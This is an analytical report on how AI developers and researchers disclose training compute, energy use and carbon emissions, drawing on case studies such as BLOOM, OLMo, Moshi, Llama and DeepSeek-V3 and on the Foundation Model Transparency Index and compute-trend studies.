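Hugging Face model cards have a metadata field for training emissions in grams of CO2-equivalent. Developers can also state the source of the figure, the type of training it covers, and the location and hardware used. Castaño, Martínez-Fernández and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Carbon Footprint of Hugging Face's ML Models*, recommended adding energy use and training time.

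Castaño and colleagues collected the metadata of all 170,464 models on Hugging Face up to March 2023 and found emissions figures for 1,417 of them, or 0.8%. About 1,293 of these came from AutoTrain, the site's automated training service, which fills in the field for the user. The developers of the other 124 or so, fewer than one in a thousand of all models, had presumably entered a figure themselves. The monthly share of models with a figure peaked at 3.12% in October 2021 and had fallen to 0.62% by March 2023. Wang and colleagues later found a still lower share across the site.

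The figures also needed cleaning because some developers had entered grams, others kilograms, and some zero. The median was 4.69 grams, so a typical entry described a very small job. The cards of well-known models such as BERT and GPT-2 listed no emissions figures.

For *Counting Carbon* (2023), Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia selected 500 papers published between 2012 and 2021 on five tasks, such as image classification and machine translation. They emailed each paper's first author to ask for missing details of the hardware, location and training time. After several reminders, they had enough information on 95 models from 77 papers, a response rate of 15.4%. Some who did not reply may have lost their records or changed their email address, so the rate does not measure how many refused.

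Even with these replies, Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia had to use each chip's rated maximum power, because hardly anyone could supply readings from years earlier, and they had no PUE figures. They estimated that the 95 models emitted about 253 tonnes in total. Elsewhere the paper gives an average of 2,020 tonnes per model for 2020 to 2022, which is impossible if the total is right. The unit was probably meant to be kilograms.

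### What became routine in papers

The best evidence on whether papers changed their reporting comes from language processing. In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) examined 13,921 papers from the main programmes of three leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used a language model to extract the type and number of GPUs from each paper, after comparing its answers with their own hand annotations of 400 papers. The share of papers that named a GPU model rose from about 30% in 2020 to 57% in 2025, and the share that also gave the number of GPUs rose from about 15% to 49%.

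This increase came as the checklists spread, and they may well have contributed, though Chen and colleagues did not test for this. The rapid growth of language models over the same period is another plausible cause, since it gave authors more reason to mention their hardware even if nobody asked.

Chen and colleagues also wanted to know whether they could calculate how much computing each paper had used. They sampled 240 papers that reported GPU use, 15 from each of 16 combinations of conference and year, and read the passages about GPUs by hand. They found some sign of consumption in 92 papers (38.3%), such as a running time, a number of runs or a count of tokens. These details varied so much that they could not generally be converted to GPU-hours without further assumptions, and Chen and colleagues gave up on measuring consumption across the whole collection.

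The audit may have missed some information because it covered only the passages that the extraction software had identified as about GPUs. It also excluded papers that named no GPU, which were about half of the total, so if the audit is representative, roughly a fifth of all papers gave any indication of how much computing they used. Authors who paid to use a company's model over the internet often had no hardware of their own to report, because the model ran on the company's chips.

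Peer review thus seems to have helped make it normal to name the chips, but not to say how long they ran. A reader can work out a maximum rate in FLOP/s from the type and number of chips, but also needs the hours to estimate energy or training compute.

Henderson and colleagues blamed the lack of reporting on the effort of measuring, and that explains part of this result. AutoTrain produced most of the emissions figures on Hugging Face because it required no effort. But authors don't need a tracker to write down how many hours a job took, and most of the papers in the audit lacked even that. Leaving it out carried little risk, since answering "no" rarely kept a paper from being published and reviewers could not check the hours behind a "yes". Conferences also cannot require reporting from a company that releases a model without submitting a paper.

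## BLOOM and the problem of what to count

Most papers in that audit did not report how long their chips had run. The developers of BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion parameters, recorded this and much else. BigScience, a project with more than a thousand researchers, built BLOOM between May 2021 and May 2022 and trained it on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer in France. *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2023) uses these records to estimate emissions from the final training run, the experiments before it, the machines' idle power and the manufacture of the hardware.

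### From GPU-hours to 50.5 tonnes

The final run lasted 118 days on an average of 384 NVIDIA A100 GPUs, which came to 1,082,990 GPU-hours. Each chip has a rated maximum power of 400 watts, and the French grid, which relies heavily on nuclear power, emitted about 57 grams of CO2-equivalent per kWh:

1,082,990 GPU-hours × 0.4 kW ≈ 433,196 kWh

433,196 kWh × 57 g per kWh ≈ 24.7 tonnes

Luccioni and colleagues call the energy used to run the training code dynamic consumption. They could not track power throughout the run, so they calculated this energy from the GPUs' rated maximum power, because the GPUs had seemed busy nearly all the time. They left out the servers' CPUs.

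The researchers measured the power of the surrounding system by comparing the part of Jean Zay that trained BLOOM in three states. With the servers off, the network, storage and cooling drew 27 kW. Turning the servers on but leaving them idle added 64 kW, and training BLOOM added another 109 kW, for a total of 200 kW. From these proportions, the researchers estimated that idle consumption had added 256,646 kWh to the run.

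NVIDIA did not disclose the carbon footprint of manufacturing its GPUs, so "Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM" used figures from similar equipment and assumed 2,500 kg of CO2-equivalent for each server and 150 kg for each GPU. The computing centre that runs Jean Zay said that it replaces equipment after six years and uses it 85% of the time. The paper therefore spread the manufacturing emissions over about 44,700 working hours and assigned BLOOM a share based on the hours it had used.

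| Component | Basis of the estimate | Emissions (tonnes) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic power | GPU-hours, rated maximum power, grid intensity | 24.7 | 48.9% |
| Idle power | Measured ratio of idle to dynamic power | 14.6 | 28.9% |
| Manufacturing | Estimates for similar hardware, spread over its working life | 11.2 | 22.2% |
| Total | | 50.5 | 100% |

The total is imprecise. Luccioni and colleagues describe the idle figure of 256,646 kWh as covering everything except dynamic power, but it matches only the 64 kW that the idle servers drew. Including the 27 kW for the network, storage and cooling would add about 6 tonnes. Some idle power is also counted twice, which raises the total, because a GPU's rated maximum already includes the power it draws when idle. If the whole system had drawn the measured 200 kW for all 118 days, it would have used 568 MWh and emitted 32 tonnes, compared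 with the published 690 MWh and 39 tonnes.

Manufacturing is the least certain component. Scope3, a carbon-accounting company, recalculated it as 20.6 tonnes, partly by using a newer estimate for the A100 and assuming a shorter working life. Outsiders can make such corrections because Luccioni and colleagues published each input separately.

The French grid affected BLOOM's emissions more than any of these choices did. BLOOM's dynamic consumption would have produced 186 tonnes at the 429 grams per kWh that Google's researchers used for GPT-3. Meta's OPT, a model of almost the same size, used 324 MWh, less than BLOOM, but emitted nearly three times as much as BLOOM actually did. Morand and colleagues' general method gave 220 tonnes for BLOOM because it assumed the wrong location and electricity mix.

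### Where the account begins and ends

An accounting boundary for energy and emissions sets which activities to count and what to include for each. BLOOM's narrowest account covers only the dynamic power of the GPUs during the final training run. Adding idle power and manufacturing doubles the emissions total for the same run. The boundary can also include other activities, such as failed runs, smaller trial models and evaluation.

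The BigScience experiments on Jean Zay used 3.46 million GPU-hours in total. Their dynamic emissions were 66.3 tonnes, of which the final run accounted for 37%, a trial model with 104 billion parameters for 23%, and evaluation for about 4%. Counting only the final run therefore understates the project's dynamic emissions by a factor of 2.7 and its GPU-hours by a factor of 3.2. The GPU-hour factor is larger because many of the experiments ran on older chips that draw less power.

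Attributing all of this work to BLOOM is a choice, since BigScience also released some of the smaller models for others to use. Luccioni and colleagues give a project total of 123.8 tonnes, including idle power and manufacturing, but this looks wrong. They seem to have added the whole project's 73.3 tonnes of idle and manufacturing emissions to the final run's 50.5 tonnes, which already include some idle and manufacturing emissions. Adding the 73.3 tonnes to the project's 66.3 tonnes of dynamic emissions would give 139.6.

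### Why the final run's share varies

The Allen Institute for AI later produced two accounts of its own open models. The first, *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025), covered the OLMo series, with up to 13 billion active parameters. The researchers logged GPU power more than once a second on one server during each run and scaled the result up to the other servers, instead of assuming that the chips ran at maximum power. In one run, the average GPU drew over 600 watts while training but only about 100 while saving its progress.

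They attributed 312 tonnes to the final runs, 159 to development and 22 to manufacturing. Leaving out manufacturing, the final runs made up 66% of emissions, so the total was 1.5 times the emissions of the final runs. Several later papers, including the institute's own second account, put the share at 50%, probably because the 2025 paper's abstract puts development at about 50% "of that of training". That means half as much as the final runs, not half of the total. Even 66% is on the high side, because the final runs include six models that the institute trained for internal experiments and never released. Counting those as development would lower the share to 60%.

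The OLMo account also shows that a carbon figure may not reflect how much energy a training run used. One model with 7 billion parameters used 149 MWh on a supercomputer that runs on hydroelectric power, and Morrison and colleagues recorded its emissions as zero. A twin model, trained elsewhere, used 114 MWh and emitted 70 tonnes.

*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026), the second account, covers Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Final runs took 1.49 million of the 8.34 million total GPU-hours, or 17.8%, so the ratio of total to final-run GPU-hours had risen to 5.6. For emissions, the ratio was 6.6, because the total of 4,251 tonnes also includes hardware manufacturing and generating synthetic training data.

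Morrison and colleagues attribute the increase to the number of training stages. After pretraining, Olmo 3 went through several more stages, and the institute ran separate experiments to find good settings for each. Development accounted for 68.5% of the GPU-hours spent on pretraining but more than 91% of those spent on each post-training stage. Post-training took much more energy for reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. The larger reasoning model used 17 times as much as the ordinary version, mostly because it had to generate a huge number of long answers to learn from.

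The 2026 total is more than eight times the 493 tonnes for the earlier series, partly because the later account multiplies GPU power by 1.74 to include the rest of the server and other computing equipment, which the earlier one left out. Without that correction, the increase would be about fivefold.

Moshi, a speech model from the French laboratory Kyutai, has a far higher factor. López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, found that its final training runs took less than 4% of the project's 3 million GPU-hours, so the whole project used more than 25 times as much computing as those runs. Designing and tuning the model took 71%. Debugging and failed runs took almost 14%, and another 11% went on safety analyses and on ablation studies, in which researchers change or remove one part of a model to see its effect. The project emitted an estimated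 319 tonnes.

| Project | What the account compares | Final runs' share | Whole project divided by final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo (2025) | Emissions, without manufacturing | 66% | 1.5 |
| BLOOM | Dynamic emissions | 37% | 2.7 |
| Olmo 3 | GPU-hours, without data generation | 17.8% | 5.6 |
| Olmo 3 | Emissions, with data generation and manufacturing | 15% | 6.6 |
| Moshi, language model only | GPU-hours | 15.5% | 6.5 |
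| Moshi, whole project | GPU-hours | under 4% | over 25 |

López-Rauhut and colleagues attribute Moshi's high factor partly to its novelty. Developers of language models can test ideas on small models and predict how larger ones will behave, but Kyutai had no such experience to draw on for speech and had to run more experiments at full size. The language model inside Moshi was a standard type, and its factor was close to Olmo 3's.

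They also point out that Kyutai was a new laboratory that built Moshi from scratch. An established developer starts each project with knowledge from earlier ones, and the experiments that produced that knowledge aren't counted in the new project's total. Part of the difference between 1.5 and 25 may therefore come from when the counting starts, and no standard factor could convert a final run's figure into a whole project's. Morrison and colleagues suggest that developers publish their own factor if they publish nothing else about development.

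### Mistral's combined total

In July 2025, the French company Mistral AI became the first large commercial developer to publish a life-cycle analysis of a language model. A life-cycle analysis covers a product's environmental effects from raw materials onwards, including water and mineral use. Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) covers Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters. In a passage quoted in Willison's blog post of the same name, the company says it carried out the study with Carbone 4, a sustainability consultancy, and ADEME, the French government's ecological transition agency. Two other consultancies, Resilio and Hubblo, then reviewed it.

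None of the other accounts received this much outside scrutiny from specialists in environmental auditing. Reviewers can find a faulty method, but their review alone does not verify an account.

Mistral's main figure is also hard to compare with the others. The 20,400 tonnes of CO2-equivalent that the company reported under the heading of training also include 18 months of use. That period is puzzling, because Mistral dated the total January 2025 and had released the model only the previous July. López-Rauhut and colleagues add that Mistral's study does not clearly mention research and development, so readers can't tell whether the total includes failed runs and trial models.

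To separate training from use, a reader would need to know what share of the total came from answering users' requests. Mistral proposed this share as one of three standard indicators for the industry, and the only one that companies could keep private. The Decoder's *Mistral AI publishes the first comprehensive life cycle assessment* reported that the company admitted its analysis was only a rough estimate. ITPro's *Mistral's new sustainability tracker tool shows the impact AI has* reported that the company also promised updates and said the results would go into ADEME's public database.

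### Dividing training emissions among uses

Some customers want to know the emissions of a single request, including a share of the model's training. Researchers at Amazon argue that nobody has an agreed way to calculate that share. Bashir, Grimaldi and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing AI Training Carbon Footprint*, start from a simple division:

training emissions per request = total training emissions ÷ requests over the model's lifetime

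The share of training emissions assigned to each use of a model depends on the total being divided and on what counts as one use. For BLOOM, the total could be 24.7 or 123.8 tonnes, a fivefold difference, depending on where the boundary is drawn. If every request gets an equal share, a one-word classification is assigned as much of the training emissions as a conversation of 4,000 tokens. Dividing emissions by tokens would be fairer for text but has no meaning for images. Dividing them by seconds of chip time would work for both, though companies would find chip time harder to forecast.

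A forecast is necessary because nobody knows during training how long customers will use a model. Bashir and colleagues found that companies had kept leading models in service for between 13 and 25 months. For an open model, even the developer may never learn how often people use it. If every company that adapts an open model reports the original's full training emissions, the same tonnes are counted thousands of times, but if none does, those tonnes are missing from the accounts.

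Bashir and colleagues multiply factors of 5 for the boundary, 6 to 25 for the unit and 2 for the lifetime, and conclude that two defensible figures for the same model could differ by more than two orders of magnitude. The product is between 60 and 250, so their conclusion holds only when the unit factor is above 10. The practical effect can still be large. In their example of a frontier model with a narrow boundary, training's share of the emissions per request falls from 94% at 10 million requests a day to 2% at 10 billion.

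They propose that developers start reporting immediately, without waiting for a perfect method. Developers would first report the final training run, including all of its power use, estimated manufacturing emissions and the average carbon intensity of the local grid, and state roughly how much they had left out. They would add research and development once they had collected the data. Common rules, like those that already exist for the environmental declarations of physical products, would settle questions that no company can settle alone, such as how to divide emissions between an original model and its adaptations. Companies would also publish a provisional figure for emissions per request, update it as usage data came in, and correct it when they retired the model.

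A developer could meet the plan's initial standard by reporting a figure for the final run alone, which may leave out most of the computing. For Moshi, that figure would have covered less than 4% of it. The requirement to estimate omissions would help only if developers took it seriously. Amazon also has an interest in the outcome, since it sells cloud computing and the plan relies partly on emissions data that cloud companies give their customers.

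### Access to machines and logs

Luccioni and colleagues could measure idle power because the operators of a public supercomputer let them compare its servers when switched off, idle and at work. When they later studied BLOOM answering requests on a rented Google machine, they had no such access, so they could record total energy use but not separate idle from dynamic power. The Allen Institute got the efficiency of its main data centre from the operator and the carbon intensity from the local electricity company.

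Kyutai's staff had kept logs of 3,534 training runs for Moshi, and one of the model's developers extracted the data and answered questions about them. The logs held no power readings, so López-Rauhut and colleagues assumed that the GPUs ran at 95% of their maximum power. They also had to omit extra machines that Kyutai had rented for three months, because they lacked details about that hardware. Each of these accounts depended on the developer's cooperation, which no law required, and the authors risked little more than embarrassment if they made an error.

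Reviews published in 2026 identify no developer of the most capable models that has matched this level of detail. López-Rauhut and colleagues found that Google and Meta had estimated emissions from the final training of particular models but left out research and development. Bashir and colleagues call BLOOM the only frontier language model with a full breakdown of its emissions, although "frontier" is a generous term for a model from 2022. For GPT-4, Raza and colleagues could give only a range of outside estimates, from 4,240 to 18,870 tonnes. They note that the general rules on corporate sustainability reporting do not require emissions figures for training individual models.

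The best available figure, an outside estimate cited by Morrison and colleagues, is that final training runs account for 10–23% of spending on research and development computing at three major AI companies. If emissions were proportional to spending, counting only the final runs would understate total emissions from that computing by a factor of 4 to 10.

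## What companies publish about their own models

Companies that train large models decide for themselves what to disclose about the training runs. Meta has published GPU-hours and emissions for each generation of Llama, its family of downloadable language models, while OpenAI published neither for GPT-4.

### Meta's Llama tables

The paper on the first LLaMA models, from February 2023, gave the fullest account. For each of four model sizes, it listed GPU-hours, the chip's rated power, energy and emissions. Meta also estimated that developing the models took 2,048 chips about five months, used 2,638 MWh and emitted 1,015 tonnes of CO2-equivalent. The project total was 3.4 times the 777 MWh used by the four final runs.

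Meta left this development total out of its later tables, which cover only models it released. Dividing each emissions figure by the energy the chips would have used at their rated power gives nearly the same result every time:

| Release | GPU-hours | Rated power per chip | Emissions (tonnes) | Tonnes per MWh at rated power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (February 2023) | 1.77 million | 400 W | 300 | 0.42 |
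| Llama 2 (July 2023) | 3.3 million | 350–400 W | 539 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3 (April 2024) | 7.7 million | 700 W | 2,290 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 (July 2024) | 39.3 million | 700 W | 11,390 | 0.41 |
| Llama 4 (April 2025) | 7.4 million | 700 W | 1,999 | 0.39 |

The factor of 0.42 comes from the first paper, where Meta multiplied the chips' energy by a PUE of 1.1 and by 0.385 tonnes per MWh, roughly the American average. The later figures fit nearly the same factor, so they add little information beyond the GPU-hours and the chip's name, and they can't be used to check the hours. The factor also doesn't account for where a model was trained. Meta applied it to BLOOM for comparison and got 183 tonnes for the final run, more than seven times what BLOOM's developers had calculated for the same chips on the French grid.

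Readers can also misread which models a total covers. Raza and colleagues list 539 tonnes beside the Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters, but that is the sum for four model sizes, and the 70-billion-parameter model accounts for 291 tonnes of it. Llama 4's low total covers two models, Scout and Maverick, and leaves out Behemoth, a much larger model that Meta was still training and had used as a teacher for Maverick.

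### Thousands of tonnes or zero

The Llama 3.1 model card gives two emissions totals for the same training, 11,390 tonnes and zero. Both follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the accounting standard that most large companies use. The higher, "location-based" total uses the average carbon intensity of the grids that supply the data centres. The "market-based" total of zero is based on the electricity the company has contracted to buy.

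A company can buy certificates that each represent one megawatt-hour of renewable generation. If it buys one for every megawatt-hour it uses, its market-based emissions from electricity are zero, even if a data centre ran through the night on power from a gas plant. Meta says that it has matched all its electricity use with renewable energy since 2020, so every training run it reports by this method has zero emissions, whatever its size. Before it used this method, Meta gave a single emissions total in the model cards for Llama 2 and Llama 3 and said that its sustainability programme offset all of it.

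The contracts may do some good, since they can help pay for new wind and solar farms, but a market-based figure of zero can't be used to estimate how much compute a training run used. With the location-based figure of 11,390 tonnes, a reader can divide by 0.41 to get about 27.5 GWh at the chips' rated power, and then work out the GPU-hours. An emissions figure can therefore give a rough idea of training compute only if the company used the location-based method.

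### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

DeepSeek gave no energy or emissions figure for DeepSeek-V3, but it estimated the cost of the training run. Its technical report counted 2.664 million GPU-hours for pretraining, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for post-training, a total of 2.788 million. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that came to $5.576 million. The report stated that this figure excluded earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. The figure also excluded salaries and used the rental price in place of DeepSeek's actual spending on chips.

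Few people paid attention to that sentence in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3. Many commentators took $5.6 million as the cost of R1, or of all the work that led to it, and compared it with the billions that American companies were spending on data centres. On 27 January, NVIDIA lost almost $600 billion of its market value. Investors had other reasons to sell, chiefly how well R1 performed, but nearly every account of the sell-off mentioned the $5.6 million figure.

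In 2025, readers mistook the cost of DeepSeek's final training run for the cost of the whole project. They had made the opposite mistake in 2019, when they took the emissions of a whole architecture search for those of training one model. DeepSeek has not published a total for the project. If the project used 5.6 times as many GPU-hours as the final run, as Olmo 3 did, it would have cost about $31 million at the same hourly price, excluding the extra training for R1.

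A fair comparison is between final training runs. Training the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, took 30.84 million GPU-hours, eleven times as many as DeepSeek-V3, on chips with the same peak speed. DeepSeek's efficiency was therefore real and large. Readers could see this only because both companies had voluntarily published their GPU-hours.

### OpenAI's reasons for withholding

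OpenAI published GPT-3's training compute in 2020, which later allowed Google's researchers to estimate the model's emissions. But its GPT-4 technical report, published in March 2023, gave no details of the model's size, hardware, training compute or data, citing competition and safety. OpenAI plainly had the compute figure, because the report includes charts in which it predicts GPT-4's performance from much smaller models, though they show compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's.

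The commercial argument for withholding training details is that rivals could use them without publishing anything themselves. They could estimate roughly what performance a given amount of computing produces from a FLOP count published beside a model's test results, and details of the hardware would show how efficiently the developer used it. The safety argument is that a detailed recipe helps others build equally capable models sooner, including people who take fewer precautions, and may encourage companies to race each other.

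*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2023) answers the commercial argument against disclosure by pointing to what competitors had disclosed. It checked ten companies for 100 kinds of information and found 82 that at least one company had disclosed, so the others seemed unlikely to suffer serious damage if they did the same. This reply is reasonable for energy and emissions, which Meta had published, but not for training compute, which no company had disclosed to the index's standard. Meta also gives its models away, so it has less to protect than a company that sells access.

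A stronger reply is that a rival could know a run took 10^25 FLOP without knowing how to build the model. An energy figure reveals even less, since it converts only roughly into training compute. OpenAI's reasons therefore justify withholding GPT-4's design better than withholding its electricity use. They also don't rule out telling a regulator in confidence. OpenAI planned to share more technical details with outside parties, who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

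### Which literature the transparency index drew on

Bommasani and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, scored each company on its flagship model. Each of the 100 indicators is a yes-or-no question worth one point. Two researchers independently scored every answer, agreed on 85% of them and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could then contest their scores.

Seven of the indicators concern computing. For each, the index cites works that had called for developers to share that kind of information. Five of these works come from the environmental research described earlier. The other two are a study by Sevilla and colleagues (2022) of how training compute has grown over time, and work by Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) on how large a model should be for a given amount of compute.

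| Indicator in 2023 | Works cited | Companies that met it, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute usage | Henderson and colleagues; Strubell and colleagues | 0 |
| Development duration | Sevilla and colleagues; Hoffmann and colleagues | 2 |
| Compute hardware | Sevilla and colleagues; Hoffmann and colleagues | 2 |
| Hardware owner | Sevilla and colleagues; Hoffmann and colleagues | 5 |
| Energy usage | Lacoste and colleagues; Patterson and colleagues | 1 |
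| Carbon emissions | Lacoste and colleagues; Patterson and colleagues | 2 |
| Broader environmental impact | Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia; Strubell and colleagues | 0 |

As expected, the index cites carbon studies for its energy and carbon indicators. But it also cites environmental papers for compute usage, which developers would normally report in FLOP, the unit that laws use. It cites research on compute trends and scaling for the hardware, its owner and the length of the run. In this one voluntary scheme, at least, the environmental request became a request for training compute as well. The citations are weaker evidence about motives, since they show who had asked for a figure but not how anyone wanted to use it.

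The index may also have influenced legislation. In the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) say that the European Union built the first edition into the AI Act's transparency requirements. They run the index, so this is their own account of its impact.

A company had to report its compute usage to one significant figure and make clear which runs the number covered. That would not always be precise enough for a regulator, because a company that reported 1 × 10^25 FLOP could have used anything from 0.95 to 1.5 × 10^25, a range that straddles the European threshold.

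The companies earned an average of 17% of the computing points in 2023. Meta and Stability AI, which makes image models, each met four of the seven indicators. OpenAI met one, for naming the owner of its hardware. Hugging Face also met only one, even though BLOOM had the most detailed carbon account of any large model. Its score was for BLOOMZ, a further-trained version of BLOOM, and Bommasani and colleagues warn that documentation for an original model may not apply to models derived from it.

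### Scores from 2023 to 2025

For the second edition, the Stanford team asked companies to submit reports instead of searching for public information itself. Fourteen of the 19 developers it approached did so. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reports that the average score rose from 37 to 58, and the share of computing points that companies earned rose from 17% to 51%. Six companies released new information about their training compute, four about energy and two about emissions. Much of the improvement came from information that companies first disclosed through this process, which added 14.2 points to the average. OpenAI's total rose by one point, in an area other than computing.

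The new figures were not always reliable. Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, reported training on 1,024 A100 chips for 74 days, which is 1.82 million GPU-hours, but gave the total as 910,000. Its other figures support the higher number. The 8.2 × 10^23 FLOP it reported would mean a utilisation of about 40% over 1.82 million GPU-hours, but an implausible 80% over 910,000. The 812 MWh it reported would mean 892 watts per chip over 910,000 GPU-hours, more than twice the chip's rated power. The index tests only whether a company has disclosed a figure, so readers have to check its accuracy themselves.

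In 2025, the average score fell to 40.69. Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI for the first time, and found that training compute was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. Mistral's fell by 37 points in the year it published its life-cycle analysis. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, had reported its training compute (6 × 10^23 FLOP), energy use and emissions in 2024. It disclosed none of the three in 2025 but still came third overall.

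Part of the fall in the average score comes from stricter criteria. Stanford CRFM's project page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), says that the team made several indicators harder to satisfy, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* advises readers to keep the new criteria in mind. To get the point for compute, for instance, a company now has to explain how it measured or estimated the figure. The three averages also cover different sets of companies. For both reasons, they can't show how much disclosure declined overall, but some companies, such as AI21 Labs, did stop publishing figures they had published before.

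The 2025 edition has nine computing indicators. They separate compute for the final training run from total compute, including research, and they cover water use. Another new indicator covers how a company allocates compute among internal teams. Wan and colleagues still give environmental reasons for asking about computing, but they now also cite the scale of spending and the geopolitics of GPUs.

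Members of the Frontier Model Forum all scored near the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. That would explain why disclosure can fall so easily, since a company that stops publishing its GPU-hours loses only a few points on the index.

### What later releases kept

In an October 2026 audit, *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman examined the same problem model by model. They applied 24 of the 2025 indicators to 41 entries from 17 model families. Each entry is one release or a group of variants that share documentation. All the models were available to download, so the sample leaves out the most secretive developers. Islam and Zaman used a language model to extract evidence and propose scores, then both checked every decision, although the second checker could see the first one's work.

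They kept four computing indicators: final-run compute, duration, hardware and compute provider. They left out energy, carbon and water because they were interested in what readers need to know about how a model was pretrained. By then, researchers could audit the reporting of training runs without any reference to the environment.

Scores fell in 11 of 24 comparisons between successive releases in a model family, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. Releases lost credit on computing indicators ten times and gained it six times. Eight of the ten losses concerned the hardware or its provider. Only one concerned the amount of compute, mainly because hardly any model had earned credit for that. Only two entries, OLMo 2 and Cerebras-GPT, met the criterion for final-run compute, while 24 named their hardware or its provider in enough detail to earn credit.

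A missing point does not always mean a missing figure, as three well-documented models show:

- **Llama 3.1** received no credit for final-run compute because Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP without saying how it got there. Yet Meta also gave 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, and the short formula turns these into 3.8 × 10^25.
- **DeepSeek-V3** earned only the hardware point out of the four, even though outsiders can calculate its training compute both from its design and from its GPU-hours.
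- **Olmo 3** lost the compute point that OLMo 2 had earned, but the Allen Institute has published a separate and unusually full account of its GPU-hours.

The audit therefore measures how well companies document their models in one place, and understates what a determined reader can find out. Islam and Zaman caution that a lost point does not mean a company withdrew anything, because they gave a new release credit for earlier documentation only where the developer said it still applied. DeepSeek's decline is harder to explain this way. Its total score fell with each of its last three releases in the sample, from 6 to 3, and neither of the two models after DeepSeek-V3 met any of the computing criteria.

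In 2026, Raza and colleagues checked the model cards of five base models. Four gave GPU-hours, but three of the five models were Meta's, so the result reflects one company's habit more than the industry's. None of the five cards gave water use. Raza and colleagues also checked five derivatives, which are models adapted or compressed from existing ones. None of these gave GPU-hours, energy, emissions or water use, including Meta's own compressed version of a Llama model.

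Raza and colleagues worry about the derivatives because there are so many of them. They count 146 from Llama 3 and estimate that together these could use between half and three times the 7.7 million GPU-hours that Meta used to train the originals. Their own inputs do not support this estimate. They put each derivative at no more than 500 GPU-hours, so 146 would use at most 73,000, less than 1% of the original training. Reaching even half would take 7,700 derivatives at 500 GPU-hours each. On these numbers, the base models account for nearly all the computing, so a missing figure for a base model leaves a much larger gap in the record than a missing figure for a derivative.

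## The public record of training compute

Like environmental researchers, a second group wanted developers to publish these figures. Since 2018, it has collected FLOP counts to explain how AI has improved and to forecast what comes next. This work began with OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a post by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez that most later papers call "AI and Compute".

Amodei and Hernandez attributed progress in AI to better algorithms, more data and more compute, and tracked compute because it was the easiest to measure. They thought it would be a mistake to assume that the growth in compute would soon stop, and concluded that work on safety and malicious use had to start at once. They mentioned power consumption only when discussing new chips, noting that operations per watt correlate with operations per dollar.

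### A doubling time and its revisions

Amodei and Hernandez analysed 15 systems. They counted operations from a system's design if its paper gave enough detail, and otherwise worked from the hardware, usually assuming a utilisation of 33%. For AlexNet they could do both:

1.2 million images × 90 passes × 0.75 billion multiply-adds × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10^17 FLOP

2 GPUs × 5.5 days × 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 33% ≈ 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP

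Other estimates in "AI and Compute" were less certain. For a translation system, it multiplied the compute of a smaller research version by about 32, because the production model had needed between 10 and 100 times as much. "AI and Compute" claimed to measure the compute used to train a single model, but its figure for an architecture search covers all 12,800 networks that the search tried. It aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three, which is good enough for a trend that covers a 300,000-fold increase.

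OpenAI's 2018 analysis "AI and Compute" found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. In 2019, OpenAI added systems going back to 1959 and found that compute had doubled about every two years before 2012, close to the rate at which chips were improving.

Later research cast doubt on the 3.4-month figure. In 2021, Alex Lyzhov pointed out that GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, had needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from 2017. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) then compiled figures for 123 systems in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* and found slower growth than OpenAI had.

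| Analysis | Systems | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 | 2012 to 2018 | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, all systems | 19 | 1952 to 2010 | 21.3 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, ordinary systems | 72 | 2010 to 2022 | 5.7 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, very large systems | 16 | late 2015 to 2022 | 9.9 months |

Sevilla and colleagues explained the discrepancy by splitting recent systems into two groups. Starting with AlphaGo in late 2015, a few large companies trained models that used about 100 times as much compute as others of their time. OpenAI had drawn a single line through small early systems and the first of these larger models, so the line was steeper than the trend in either group. Lyzhov's comparison began with one of the larger models, so it showed almost no growth.

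Forecasts depend heavily on the doubling time chosen. Over four years, doubling every 3.4 months gives growth of nearly 18,000-fold, while doubling every 9.9 months gives 29-fold. The slower figure was also uncertain. Sevilla and colleagues had picked out the very large systems by intuition and found a statistical rule for the choice afterwards, and they warned that the apparent slowdown might be noise. More recent data support that warning. In 2026, Epoch AI estimated that training compute for the leading language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling roughly every five months.

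### Epoch AI's database

According to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*, the group behind the 2022 study started as volunteers a year earlier and founded Epoch AI after the paper's success. The data they collected for the paper became Epoch AI's public database, which had grown to 3,731 models by November 2026.

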